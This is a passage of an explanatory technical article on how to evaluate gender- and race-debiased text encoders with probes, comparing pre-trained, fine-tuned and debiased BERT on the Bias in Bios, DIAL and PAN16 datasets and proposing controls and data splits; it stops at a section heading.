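# Evaluating debiased representations by probing pre-trained, fine-tuned and debiased encoders

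## Encoders, protected attributes and probes

A language encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. This vector is the text's representation, and other programs use it in place of the text. A representation that helps a program sort job candidates by profession usually also contains information the task doesn't need, such as whether the candidate is a man or a woman. Debiasing methods try to remove such a property, called the protected attribute, while keeping the rest of the representation usable. To check the result, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the protected attribute from the debiased vectors. If the probe does better than a guess made without the vectors, they still contain information about the attribute, which is called leakage. Researchers usually run the same probe on the encoder before debiasing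 too, because a score on debiased vectors means little without a comparison.

By convention, z stands for the protected attribute and y for the label that the representation should still predict, the target task.

### One biography through BERT

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) gives the invented biography of Nancy Lee, a registered nurse. Its second sentence is "She graduated from Lehigh University, with honours in 1998," and the text then describes her years of experience with weight loss surgery, diabetes and so on. The researchers remove the first sentence, which names the occupation, and train a classifier to predict "nurse" from the rest. Occupation is y and gender is z. The words "She" and "Nancy" in the remaining text reveal her gender.

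De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "mr" and "ms" from every biography. Their classifiers had recognised some occupations better in men and others better in women, and deleting these words reduced the differences but did not eliminate them. Other words in a biography also correlate with gender, and no one can list them all, which is a good reason to change the vector rather than the text.

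Most of these studies use the encoder BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BERT*. It splits the biography into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and puts a classification marker (CLS) in front of them. Each token starts as a vector that encodes its identity and position. Twelve layers then update these vectors, and in each layer every token's vector takes in information from all the other tokens, to its left and right. The marker has no content of its own, so anything its final vector holds about Nancy Lee must have come from the other tokens. This final CLS vector, written h, is the representation of her biography and consists of 768 numbers in the base version of BERT.

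Later work has moved to larger language models and sometimes gets h in other ways. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, average the vectors of all the tokens when they use a DeepSeek or Llama model, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers for DeepSeek. What follows is the same for either way of getting h.

A profession classifier on top of h can be very simple. It multiplies h by a matrix W with one row for each of 28 occupations, which gives 28 scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

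$$P(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

The simplest gender probe has the same form, with two rows instead of 28. Many probes add a hidden layer or two to pick up patterns that a single matrix misses. In both cases, the encoder's weights stay frozen while the probe trains, and the probe's only input is the 768 numbers.

BERT's own weights come from up to two rounds of training. In the first, pre-training, Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of those, and trained the network to predict the original tokens. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another in the source text. Neither exercise uses labels for profession or gender. In the second round, fine-tuning, a user adds a classifier such as W and adjusts all 110 million weights together to predict the labels on a set of biographies.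 Fine-tuning produces a separate encoder for each task.

Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning, because it has been trained only on next-sentence prediction. Even so, probes can recover the gender of almost every biography's subject from it, and usually the profession. In *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2022) trained probes on the CLS vectors of a BERT that had never seen a profession label. The probes predicted the correct profession for 80.9% of biographies and the correct gender for 99.6%. Chance levels, obtained by always predicting the largest class, are about 29% and 54%. Leakage is the amount by which a probe's accuracy on the protected attribute z, here gender, exceeds chance.

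### Ways to debias

Researchers can remove z while training the encoder on the target task, which changes the encoder's weights, or they can remove it afterwards from the encoder's output vectors. The second approach, post-hoc erasure, leaves the encoder unchanged and adds a function g that maps each vector h to a cleaned vector g(h). Post-hoc erasure takes less compute, and it works for someone who has the vectors but no access to the model that produced them. We use "debiased encoder" to mean the whole pipeline, including g where there is one.

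Methods also differ in whether they use labels for the target task, y. All the methods here need examples with z labels to identify what to remove. A method without y labels aims to keep everything except z, so that the vectors remain useful for any later task, while a method with y labels only has to preserve information about y. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi call the two settings unconstrained and constrained debiasing. Akbari and colleagues call them unsupervised and supervised erasure, which is slightly misleading because both use z labels. The difference matters when y and z are correlated. Most nurses in the biographies are women, so hospital vocabulary is evidence of gender, and a method without profession labels may remove it even though it helps identify nurses.

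The choice between a frozen and a fine-tuned encoder and the choice of whether to use target labels in erasure do not fully determine each other. Akbari and colleagues run post-hoc erasure on frozen and on fine-tuned BERT vectors, with and without the target labels y, which are professions. When erasure runs without labels on fine-tuned vectors, the labels still influence the result, because fine-tuning has already arranged the vectors around professions.

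A few methods recur throughout this literature.

**Adversarial training** works during task training. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict z from h, while the encoder learns to predict y and to make the adversary fail. With L for prediction error, c for the task classifier and λ for the weight on removal, the adversary minimises L(adv(h), z), and the encoder and task classifier minimise

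$$L(c(h), y) - \lambda\, L(\mathrm{adv}(h), z)$$

Most BERT studies use the Adversarial Scrubber (AdS) as a point of reference. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021). AdS places a small two-layer network between BERT and the two classifiers, and mainly pushes the adversary's output towards maximum uncertainty.

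**INLP** (iterative nullspace projection) is a post-hoc method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) present in *Null It Out*. They train a linear classifier with weights W to predict z, then project every vector h onto the nullspace of W, using a matrix P for which WPh = 0. A linear classifier can usually still predict z from other directions, so they train a new one on the projected vectors and project again. They run 300 rounds for BERT on the biographies. When z has two values, each round removes at most one dimension, so at least 468 of the 768 remain. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the method protects only against linear classifiers.

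**FaRM** (fairness-aware rate maximization), by Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, uses the rate-distortion function, which is the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors to a given precision. This number is small when the vectors are similar. FaRM trains a network to increase it within each class of z, so that the women's biographies no longer share a pattern that a classifier can find. Without target labels, FaRM also increases the number for the whole set, to preserve information. With target labels, it decreases the number for the whole set, which pushes the two groups into the same region, and relies on the task loss to preserve information about y.

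**Obliviator**, from Akbari and colleagues, is post hoc like INLP but also aims to stop nonlinear classifiers from predicting z. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a kernel measure that adds up how strongly smooth functions of the vector can correlate with functions of z. For suitable kernels, the measure is zero only if the vector and z are statistically independent. Obliviator lowers it over many small rounds, each of which also maintains the vector's dependence on y, or on the original vectors if there are no y labels.

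### Why the adversary's own score is not enough

Adversarial training seems to provide its own test of whether the protected attribute has been removed, because the adversary is a classifier that predicts z from h. If its accuracy falls to chance, the attribute should be gone. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) tested whether this is true.

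Elazar and Goldberg trained their encoder on tweets. It was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. In the main experiment, y was sentiment and z was the author's race, and the data were balanced so that guessing would score 50% on either. After 50 passes through the data with the encoder trained against an adversary, the adversary's accuracy on the development set was 49.0%. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to predict race from its vectors. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and was trained on the same tweets, but it reached 56.0% on the same development set. When they repeated the attack with 166,000 tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

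They found the same gap in three other settings. In all four the adversary ended near 50%.

| Target task / attribute | Attacker, no adversary in training | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, without → with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment / race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mention / race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mention / gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
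| Mention / age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed about half of the race leakage or somewhat more in one setting, and rather less in the other. It reduced gender and age leakage by only a point or two, although the adversary's performance made the removal look complete. Elazar and Goldberg then tried larger adversaries, heavier weights on removal, and several adversaries at once. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy in the sentiment and race setting to 54.8%, but no configuration stopped the leakage in every setting.

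Elazar and Goldberg found that even the encodings of the training tweets leaked the protected attribute, so overfitting alone does not explain the leakage. They trained attackers on 90% of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10%, where the attackers still scored between 58.1% and 64.3%. Rare words may partly explain this. The tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets on which they disagreed, and adversarial training has few chances to correct the vector of a word that appears only a handful of times.

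Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found a starker case while building AdS. One of their loss terms penalised the encoder whenever the adversary assigned high probability to the correct class. With only two classes, the encoder reduced this penalty by producing vectors that led the adversary to predict the wrong one. Reliably wrong predictions of a two-valued attribute still reveal its value, so a new probe can recover it by learning the reverse mapping. In general, an adversary at chance shows only that this adversary, with its current weights, cannot predict the attribute from the encoder's vectors. A probe is trained afterwards, on vectors that no longer change.

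The size of the effect is disputed. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, re-examined the mention-detection experiments and found that the attacker generalised poorly to new tweets of the same kind and to other domains. They concluded that it had relied on correlations peculiar to the sample. This fits poorly with the 59.7% on unseen tweets, though that figure comes from the sentiment task. If Barrett and colleagues are right, the encoders may have held less general information about the tweets' authors than the table suggests. A separate probe is still needed, because the adversary's score was wrong even for the data it had trained on. But the probe also needs to be tested on texts from outside its training sample.

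### Three datasets

Nearly all the comparisons use the same three collections of English text.

| Dataset | Target task (y) | Protected attribute (z) | Larger class of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | 28 professions | Gender | 53.7% male |
| DIAL, sentiment | Happy or sad | Race, inferred from dialect | 50% or 63.1%, depending on the version |
| DIAL, mention | Addresses another user or not | Race, inferred from dialect | 50% |
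| PAN16 | Addresses another user or not | Gender; age (18–34 or 35+) | 50% to about 53.5% |

**Bias in Bios** is the source of the Nancy Lee example. De-Arteaga and colleagues extracted 397,340 biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns, which restricts it to two values. They used 65% of the biographies for training, 10% for development and 25% for testing. The number of biographies per profession varies widely, from 118,400 for professors, about 30% of the total, to 1,406 for rappers. Later copies of the dataset are slightly smaller because some pages are no longer available; Ravfogel and colleagues used 393,423 biographies. Akbari and colleagues report the gender shares of 53.7% and 46.3%.

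**DIAL** consists of tweets from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor presented in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). A statistical model inferred the race labels from the words of the tweets and the demographics of the places they came from, rather than from self-reports. The two labels are actually dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg kept tweets that the model labeled with more than 80% confidence and used dialect as a stand-in for Black and white authors. The stand-in is rough because, as *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) notes, not all African-Americans speak the dialect and not all its speakers are African-American. Because the label depends partly on the wording, the wording predicts it unusually well. A network that Elazar and Goldberg trained directly on race reached 83.9%, against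 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age in PAN16. They also derived the target labels automatically, sentiment from emojis and mention from the "@" tags that address another user, and then deleted the emojis or tags from the text.

Papers report different class shares for DIAL, which affects how a probe's accuracy should be interpreted. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their version. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who used the same code, also call their data balanced and put chance for race at 50%. Akbari and colleagues report 63.07% Standard American English and 54.57% happy tweets for the sentiment version, and an even split only for the mention version. A probe that predicts race with 60% accuracy shows leakage if the classes are balanced, but at Akbari and colleagues' 63.07% it does worse than always guessing Standard American English.

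**PAN16** comes from a 2016 competition to predict authors' age and gender, which Rangel, Rosso and colleagues describe in *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016*. Its labels are better than DIAL's because annotators looked up the 436 Twitter users on LinkedIn, taking gender from name and photograph, and age from a birth date or the year the person started a degree. Elazar and Goldberg balanced these classes too, while the baselines that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi subtract from their probe scores come to about 53.5% for gender and 51.6% for age. The dataset's main weakness is that it covers too few people. Elazar and Goldberg's 160,000 training tweets average several hundred per author, and if one author's tweets fall on both sides of a split, a probe can beat chance by recognising the individual without learning anything general about how men or older people write.

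## What the pre-trained and the fine-tuned encoder each tell you

An encoder debiased during task training has learned the target task and has also been pushed to lose the protected attribute. Either change can alter what a probe finds. If researchers compare the debiased encoder only with the pre-trained BERT it started as, they attribute the effects of ordinary fine-tuning, good or bad, to the debiasing method. The fine-tuned encoder learned the same task from the same labels without debiasing, so researchers can separate the two effects by including it in the comparison.

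The more important baseline is the encoder the user would otherwise have used. For someone who has been using off-the-shelf BERT vectors, that is the pre-trained encoder, and the comparison shows how much less the debiased vectors reveal. Someone with a task and labels would probably have fine-tuned BERT anyway, so the fine-tuned encoder is the more relevant baseline for them.

### The AdS experiment

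Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues used both baselines in their 2021 study of AdS. The two layers that AdS adds to BERT, called the scrubber, turn h into a new vector u, which the task classifier c and the adversary both take as input. BERT, the scrubber and the task classifier train together to minimise

$$L(c(u), y) - \lambda_1 H(\mathrm{adv}(u)) + \lambda_2\, \delta(\mathrm{adv}(u), z)$$

The first term is the task error. The entropy H measures the adversary's uncertainty, and δ penalizes a high probability on the correct class. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly training discourages the encoder from representing z.

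The researchers then trained new probes for y and z on four representations: h from pre-trained BERT, h from BERT fine-tuned on the task without an adversary, h from the BERT inside the trained AdS model, and the scrubber's output u. They scored each probe by F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of a class that are correct with the share of that class's members it finds.

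Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's FaRM paper includes the same comparison and adds the mention task on DIAL. It reports attribute scores as margins over the largest class's score, and adding that score back gives the F1 values for PAN16 and DIAL mention. Each cell below lists the results for pre-trained BERT, fine-tuned BERT and the AdS scrubber output, in that order.

| Dataset, y / z | F1 for y | F1 for z |
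|---|---|---|
| Biographies, profession / gender | 74.3 → 99.9 → 99.9 | 99.2 → 62.3 → 57.1 |
| DIAL, sentiment / race | 63.9 → 76.9 → 72.9 | 74.3 → 81.7 → 58.2 |
| DIAL, mention / race | 66.1 → 81.7 → 81.1 | 74.6 → 78.7 → 71.7 |
| PAN16, mention / gender | 72.3 → 89.7 → 89.7 | 60.9 → 68.6 → 58.4 |
| PAN16, mention / age | 72.8 → 89.3 → 89.2 | 57.7 → 59.0 → 52.7 |

The study also reports description lengths, a second way to score the same probes.

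### Splitting the change in leakage

Write F for the probe's F1 on z. The total change from the pre-trained to the debiased encoder is then the sum of two parts:

$$F_{\text{debiased}} - F_{\text{pre-trained}} = (F_{\text{fine-tuned}} - F_{\text{pre-trained}}) + (F_{\text{debiased}} - F_{\text{fine-tuned}})$$

The first bracket is the change due to fine-tuning and the second is the change due to debiasing. A negative number means the attribute became harder to predict. The chance level cancels out of each bracket, which is useful for DIAL because papers disagree about its chance level.

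| Dataset, z | Due to fine-tuning | Due to debiasing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | −36.9 | −5.2 | −42.1 |
| DIAL (sentiment), race | +7.4 | −23.5 | −16.1 |
| DIAL (mention), race | +4.1 | −7.0 | −2.9 |
| PAN16, gender | +7.7 | −10.2 | −2.5 |
| PAN16, age | +1.3 | −6.3 | −5.0 |

On Biographies, fine-tuning accounts for most of the drop in the gender probe's score that a comparison of only the pre-trained and debiased encoders would attribute to AdS. The total drop is 42.1 points. Training BERT to recognise professions, without any debiasing, accounts for 36.9 of them and brings the score down to 62.3. Chance is about 54, so AdS removed 5.2 of the remaining 8.3 points.

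Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on DIAL with sentiment as the task, where it raised race F1 from 74.3 to 81.7. AdS had to undo that increase before it could reduce the leakage already present in pre-trained BERT. It lowered F1 by 23.5 points relative to the fine-tuned encoder, but by only 16.1 relative to the pre-trained one, so comparing with the pre-trained encoder understates the effect of debiasing. The understatement is worse for gender on PAN16, where the reduction is 10.2 points from the fine-tuned encoder and 2.5 from the pre-trained one. Fine-tuning increased leakage in all four tweet settings and reduced it only on Biographies.

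Target-task performance also needs to be compared with both encoders. On DIAL, fine-tuning raised sentiment F1 by 13.0 points, and debiasing with AdS then lowered it by 4.0. Compared with pre-trained BERT's vectors alone, the AdS vectors predict sentiment 9.0 points better and race 16.1 points worse, which makes it look as if debiasing improved the task.

The word "due" needs a little care here, because AdS fine-tunes and debiases the encoder at the same time. The fine-tuned encoder comes from a separate training run, which we use to approximate what would have happened without the debiasing. The split is arithmetically exact, but how well it separates the causal effects depends on how good that approximation is.

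### Why fine-tuning can discard an attribute or sharpen it

The task loss contains no term for z, so fine-tuning does not directly train the encoder to preserve or remove gender information. The effect on that information depends on how the encoder's vectors must change to predict y.

On Biographies, fine-tuned BERT predicts the profession almost perfectly. Its vectors must therefore fall into 28 well-separated groups, and a vector that mostly identifies a group can hold little else. Even if a vector contained only the profession, a probe could still beat chance by guessing "woman" for every nurse. No method can bring the probe below that accuracy while the profession stays readable and correlated with gender, so part of the 8.3 points left after fine-tuning may come from the profession alone.

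A score of 99.9 is surprisingly high for 28 professions when the text omits the job title. If the encoder had seen some of the probes' test biographies during fine-tuning, the fall in gender F1 would probably be exaggerated too. The direction of the effect has better support than its size. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa (a BERT variant with a different pre-training recipe) for five passes over the same dataset and probed every layer for gender. Gender became much harder to extract in all three, especially in the final layers, where the pre-trained encoders had held the most gender information.

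Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also ran a baseline that the AdS study lacks. They fine-tuned randomly initialised networks with the same architecture on professions, which shows roughly how much gender information this training leaves in an encoder without pre-training. In many cases, the pre-trained encoders contained less extractable gender information after fine-tuning than these baseline networks did. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that fine-tuning may actively suppress gender in favour of features that serve the task. This is plausible, but a probe's score alone can't show whether fine-tuning suppressed gender information or just failed to preserve it.

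Work outside debiasing suggests a similar mechanism. *On consequences of finetuning on data with highly discriminative features* (2023) trained networks on one task and then on a second whose labels could be predicted from very easily recognised features. Afterwards, the vectors in every layer varied along far fewer independent directions, and features from the first task had eroded. Profession vocabulary might have the same effect when an encoder is fine-tuned on biographies, since a few words about surgery or tax law are often enough to identify the profession.

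But fine-tuning doesn't erase everything unrelated to the task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (2020) tested how well probes could recover grammatical structure from BERT before and after fine-tuning, and most of the changes were no larger than those between training runs with different random seeds. The probes for syntax improved when the new task was dependency parsing, which is itself grammatical. So the large loss on Biographies may not carry over to other pairs of task and attribute.

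There are at least three reasons why leakage might rise on the tweets, and one is correlation between y and z in the training data. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training their LSTM on new datasets in which each target class was 80% one group and 20% the other. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced data so that it couldn't score well by recovering the target label. Race leakage from the sentiment encoder rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, and gender leakage from the mention encoder rose from 60.1% to 64.0%. With the mention task, race leakage rose less, from 71.5% to 73.8%, and age leakage hardly rose, from 59.4% to 59.7%.

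Correlation can't fully explain the leakage, because the balanced encoders leaked as well. Another possible reason is that some words help predict both sentiment and race. Slang that signals a speaker's mood may also signal the dialect behind DIAL's race labels, so an encoder that learns to use that slang to predict sentiment would also make race easier to predict.

The third reason is that the CLS vector is a poor summary of a text before fine-tuning. In pre-trained BERT, it reaches only 63.9 on the two-class task of telling happy tweets from sad ones. Fine-tuning makes the vector encode much more of the tweet's content, which may include evidence about the author. If so, the race information may already have been in BERT's other vectors, and fine-tuning moved it into the CLS vector, where the probe could find it.

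There is some evidence that a probe's result depends on which position it reads. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found large changes in probing accuracy after fine-tuning. It concluded that changes in attention, which determines the tokens each vector draws on, could explain them just as well as changes in the linguistic information the encoder holds. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* (2024) studied Wav2Vec2, a speech encoder that represents a recording as a sequence of short frames. Probes could read a speaker's gender from most positions in the last layer of the pre-trained encoder, but only from the first and last positions after fine-tuning. A probe on a middle frame would have suggested that fine-tuning removed all gender information, while a probe on the first frame would have suggested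 that it removed almost none. BERT's CLS vector, which the task classifier uses, is also in the first position. A low gender score on it is evidence about that vector, but weaker evidence about the encoder as a whole.

### Where in the AdS model the attribute disappears

The remaining representation, h from the BERT inside the trained AdS model, shows how much of the debiasing effect comes from the encoder. On DIAL, race F1 is 81.7 for the fine-tuned encoder, 69.7 for the AdS encoder and 58.2 for the scrubber output. The encoder's weights therefore account for 12.0 points of the drop, and the two layers on top of it account for the other 11.5.

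The whole model scores 58.2 for race. Without the scrubber, its BERT encoder still leaks a good deal of race, only 4.6 points less than the pre-trained one, which matters if a user keeps only the encoder, perhaps to reuse it for another task. For age on PAN16, the AdS encoder scores 62.4, above the fine-tuned encoder's 59.0, so the scrubber does all of the removal. The AdS loss allows this because the adversary only receives u, so BERT can pass z along as long as the scrubber removes it.

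### The control this design lacks

The fine-tuned baseline also differs from AdS in having no scrubber. For AdS, the probe is applied to the scrubber's u, which is two layers closer to the task classifier than the fine-tuned encoder's h. Those two layers are trained on the task, so they may remove information about z even without the adversary, for the same reason that fine-tuning did on Biographies.

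The matched control is easy to describe. Train BERT with the same scrubber layers, on the same data and for the same time, but with λ₁ and λ₂ both set to zero, then probe u. The debiasing bracket then splits into an effect of the layers and an effect of the debiasing objective:

$$F_{\text{debiased}} - F_{\text{fine-tuned}} = (F_{\text{control}} - F_{\text{fine-tuned}}) + (F_{\text{debiased}} - F_{\text{control}})$$

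Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues varied the terms of their loss but never set both weights to zero at the same time, so we know only the sum of the two brackets.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, ran such a control on a different encoder and found that the layers mattered a lot. They used DeepMoji, a network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis, and kept its weights fixed. They added two trainable layers on top, which reduced its vectors from 2,304 numbers to 300. The task was sentiment and the protected attribute was race, on tweets from the DIAL corpus. They skewed the training tweets so that 80% of the happy ones were in African-American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English, but kept the test tweets balanced. They measured leakage with a linear probe on the last hidden layer and on the model's output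 scores for sentiment.

| Model | Race accuracy, hidden layer | Race accuracy, output scores | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMoji alone | 92.07% | 86.93% | 61.44% |
| With two layers, no adversary | 85.56% | 70.09% | 71.59% |
| With two layers and an adversary | 84.33% | 61.48% | 74.25% |

In the hidden layer, race accuracy fell by 7.74 points between the first row and the last. The layers account for 6.51 of those points and the adversary for 1.23, which is not much more than the standard deviation of 0.98 between its ten training runs. Without the middle row, a reader would have credited the adversary with the entire fall. The evidence for the adversary is stronger in the output scores, where the layers removed 16.84 points and the adversary a further 8.61, well outside the variation between runs.

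These proportions need not hold for AdS. Han and colleagues froze the encoder, so their adversary could only influence the two layers above it, and they name the fixed encoder as one reason so much leakage remained. AdS updates BERT as well as the added layers. Of its 23.5 points on DIAL, 12.0 appear in the encoder's own vector, before any added layer, and seem fairly safe to attribute to the debiasing objective. That attribution is less certain for the 11.5 points between h and u. For gender on Biographies, two extra layers of profession training could conceivably account for all 5.2 points credited to debiasing.

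FaRM with target labels largely avoids the problem. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi apply its debiasing term directly to BERT's output and put their extra layers after the vector they probe, so a fine-tuned BERT is already close to a matched control. They also varied the weight on the term, and at 0.00001 and below, the protected attribute became markedly easier to extract again on both DIAL and PAN16. This should happen if the debiasing term is what made the attribute hard to extract. Any method with such a weight can be tested in this way, as long as the runs include a weight of zero.

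### Scores from different architectures

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also compare their AdS results with those Elazar and Goldberg obtained with an LSTM three years earlier. For race on DIAL, BERT's reported leakage falls from 31.2 points without debiasing to 8.2 with AdS, a reduction of 23.0 points, although the text of the AdS paper gives it as 25. The LSTM's leakage fell from 14.5 points above chance to 6.0 with an ordinary adversary, a reduction of 8.5.

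AdS reduced leakage far more than the older method did, but slightly more leakage remained afterwards. These comparisons don't show which debiasing method works better, because the encoders differed before debiasing. BERT leaked more than twice as much race information as the LSTM, so AdS had more to remove. A small LSTM trained from scratch may leak less simply because it represents less of the text. Its sentiment accuracy of 67.4% without an adversary, against an F1 of 76.9 for fine-tuned BERT, fits that explanation. The two studies also trained different probes, and one reported accuracy while the other reported F1.

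Comparing the methods requires running both on the same encoder and reporting each against that encoder's own baselines. Han and colleagues did this on DeepMoji for several kinds of adversary and for INLP. A probe on the hidden layer predicted race with 84.33% accuracy after training with the ordinary adversary and 66.64% after INLP. Since the underlying encoder was the same, the difference reflects the methods.

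### Baselines for post-hoc erasure

For post-hoc erasure, the first baseline is the same vectors before erasure, so the right comparison is the encoder that produced them. A fine-tuned encoder is irrelevant if the vectors come from a frozen pre-trained one. If they come from a fine-tuned encoder, the pre-trained score only helps to explain how much was left to erase. On Biographies, a method starts at either around 99 or 62 for gender, depending on the encoder.

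Several studies test their method on vectors from both pre-trained and fine-tuned encoders. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tested a projection method on Biographies with pre-trained BERT, then with pre-trained RoBERTa, and then with fine-tuned models. Akbari and colleagues also use both kinds of encoder, but they split the biographies into training and test sets differently for each. Their before-and-after comparison is sound within each setting, but subtracting a pre-trained score from a fine-tuned one would mix the effect of fine-tuning with the effect of the different split.

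Any projection discards some information, so a second baseline is needed to show that a method removes z in particular. Researchers can apply an erasure of the same kind that should not affect z. *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models* (2022) trained INLP on biographies in one language and applied the resulting projection to another. On English vectors, the English projection cut gender accuracy from 99.3% to 53.7%, which is chance level, and profession accuracy from 79.9% to 78.1%. The Spanish projection left gender at 98.1% and profession at 79.5%. Removing directions in general therefore has almost no effect on gender accuracy in English, and the loss in profession accuracy comes mostly from removing gender, which is correlated with profession.

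Random erasure serves the same purpose, and it sometimes has an effect of its own. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) compares an untouched baseline, an erasure method called SAL and a random version of SAL on Llama-3.1-8B vectors for posts from question-and-answer forums. It measures the TPR gap, the difference between groups in how often a classifier correctly recognises members of a class. When the information to be removed came from users' display names, SAL reduced the gap on the Stack Overflow forum from 4.5 to 2.6, while the random version reduced it only to 4.3. On the forum about English, SAL reduced the gap from 10.2 to 7.6, but the random version reduced it to 8.3, so most of the apparent benefit there, 1.9 of 2.6 points, came without targeting.

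When the post-hoc function g is a trained network, a different matched control is needed. FaRM without target labels passes BERT's vectors through four new layers, which could lose gender information even without the debiasing term. For the control, one would train the same four layers only to preserve information, leaving out the term that acts within each class of z, and then probe their output.

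## Running the same probing procedure on every encoder

The difference between two encoders' probe scores is meaningful only if everything except the encoder stays the same. A different data split, token position or probe setting can easily shift a score by more than the 5.2 points credited to AdS on Biographies, so the procedure below keeps all three fixed.

1. Remove duplicate texts, then divide the rest into an encoder set, a probe set and a test set. Keep all texts by one author in the same set.
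2. Load the pre-trained encoder. Train the fine-tuned and debiased encoders on the encoder set, for the same number of passes. If the debiasing method adds layers, also train the control that has the layers but no debiasing objective.
3. Freeze every encoder and switch off dropout, the random silencing of units that some networks use during training.
4. Run the probe and test sets through each encoder and save one vector per text, always from the same layer and position.
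5. Standardise the vectors: subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Compute both on the probe set, separately for each encoder.
6. For each encoder, train one new probe for z and one for y on the probe set. Hold back part of that set for choosing the probe's settings, and allow every encoder the same number of attempts.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 with new random seeds.
8. Score the chosen probes on the test set, and report the mean and standard deviation over seeds next to the chance level.

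Step 6 requires new probes because, in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the adversary performed at chance but a classifier trained afterwards scored above chance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues followed the core of this procedure in their AdS study, differing mainly in the data. They trained the same default scikit-learn neural network on all four of their representations.

### Why two sets of texts are too few

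Two models learn from labels, first the encoder and then the probe. The probe should learn from texts that the encoder has not been tuned on, so the experiment needs a separate training set for each model, as well as a test set.

Fine-tuning BERT on a biography moves that biography's vector towards the right profession. Some of this movement reflects general patterns in how nurses' biographies, for example, are written, and some is memorisation. The vectors of the fine-tuning biographies therefore form more clearly separated groups than the vectors of new texts. If a probe is trained and scored on the fine-tuning biographies, its profession score will be too high. If it is trained on them but scored on new texts, its gender score may be too low, because its training vectors differ systematically from its test vectors.

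The AdS study measured accuracy and description length on different data. Description length is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using a probe, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues computed it on the training set, which they had also used to tune their encoders. The PAN16 results show how much this distorts the description length. Probes scored 89.7 on the mention task, so they misclassified roughly one tweet in ten. In a two-class task, a wrong prediction gives the true label a probability below one half, and that label then takes more than one bit to encode. The average over such tweets must therefore exceed 0.1 bits per label, but the reported description length comes to about 0.03. The encoder had evidently learned the labels of the training tweets far better than it could predict the labels of new ones.

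This problem does not affect the pre-trained encoder, which was trained without y or z labels, so the training texts are no easier for it than the test texts. The fine-tuned encoder was trained on every y label in the training set, which makes y look too easy to extract. The effect on z is harder to predict, since memorising a label may push other information out of the vector or may store details that identify the author. The debiased encoder was trained on the z labels too, and its adversary used these same examples throughout training, so the description length of z probably overstates how well the method hides z in new texts. Comparing the fine-tuned and debiased rows is therefore somewhat safer than comparing either with the pre-trained row, but the problem still affects that comparison.

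A three-way split fixes this for every row. For the 397,340 biographies, a division of 50%, 25% and 25% would give about 199,000 for the encoder and 99,000 each for the probe and the test. Post-hoc methods should also fit their erasure function g on the encoder set, since g learns from z labels too. Description length should then be computed on the probe set. The drawbacks are that the encoder trains on half the data instead of the usual 65%, and that rare classes have few test examples, with only about 350 of the 1,406 rappers in the test set. The problem is worse for PAN16, because splitting its 436 people by author leaves 109 in the test set, and a gender score based on 109 people is imprecise however many tweets they wrote.

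Duplicates matter even when no encoder has been tuned. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets used to probe encoders for grammar. In one of them, a lookup table built from the training data could label 98% of the test items. They compared BERT with a copy whose weights were random, then removed the test items that such a table could solve. On a dataset about dividing sentences into phrases, a probe with one hidden layer lost 10.4% of its accuracy on BERT's vectors and 32.4% on the random network's. The random network lost more accuracy on 11 of the 17 datasets. The repeated items had been hiding a real difference between the encoders, because a probe can memorise them from almost any vector. Biographies are especially prone to duplication because people reuse the same paragraph on several websites.

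The biographies come from Common Crawl, so the pre-training data of larger language models may include the same pages, with the first sentence that names the occupation. No split of the biographies can remove this overlap.

### The 99.9 on Biographies

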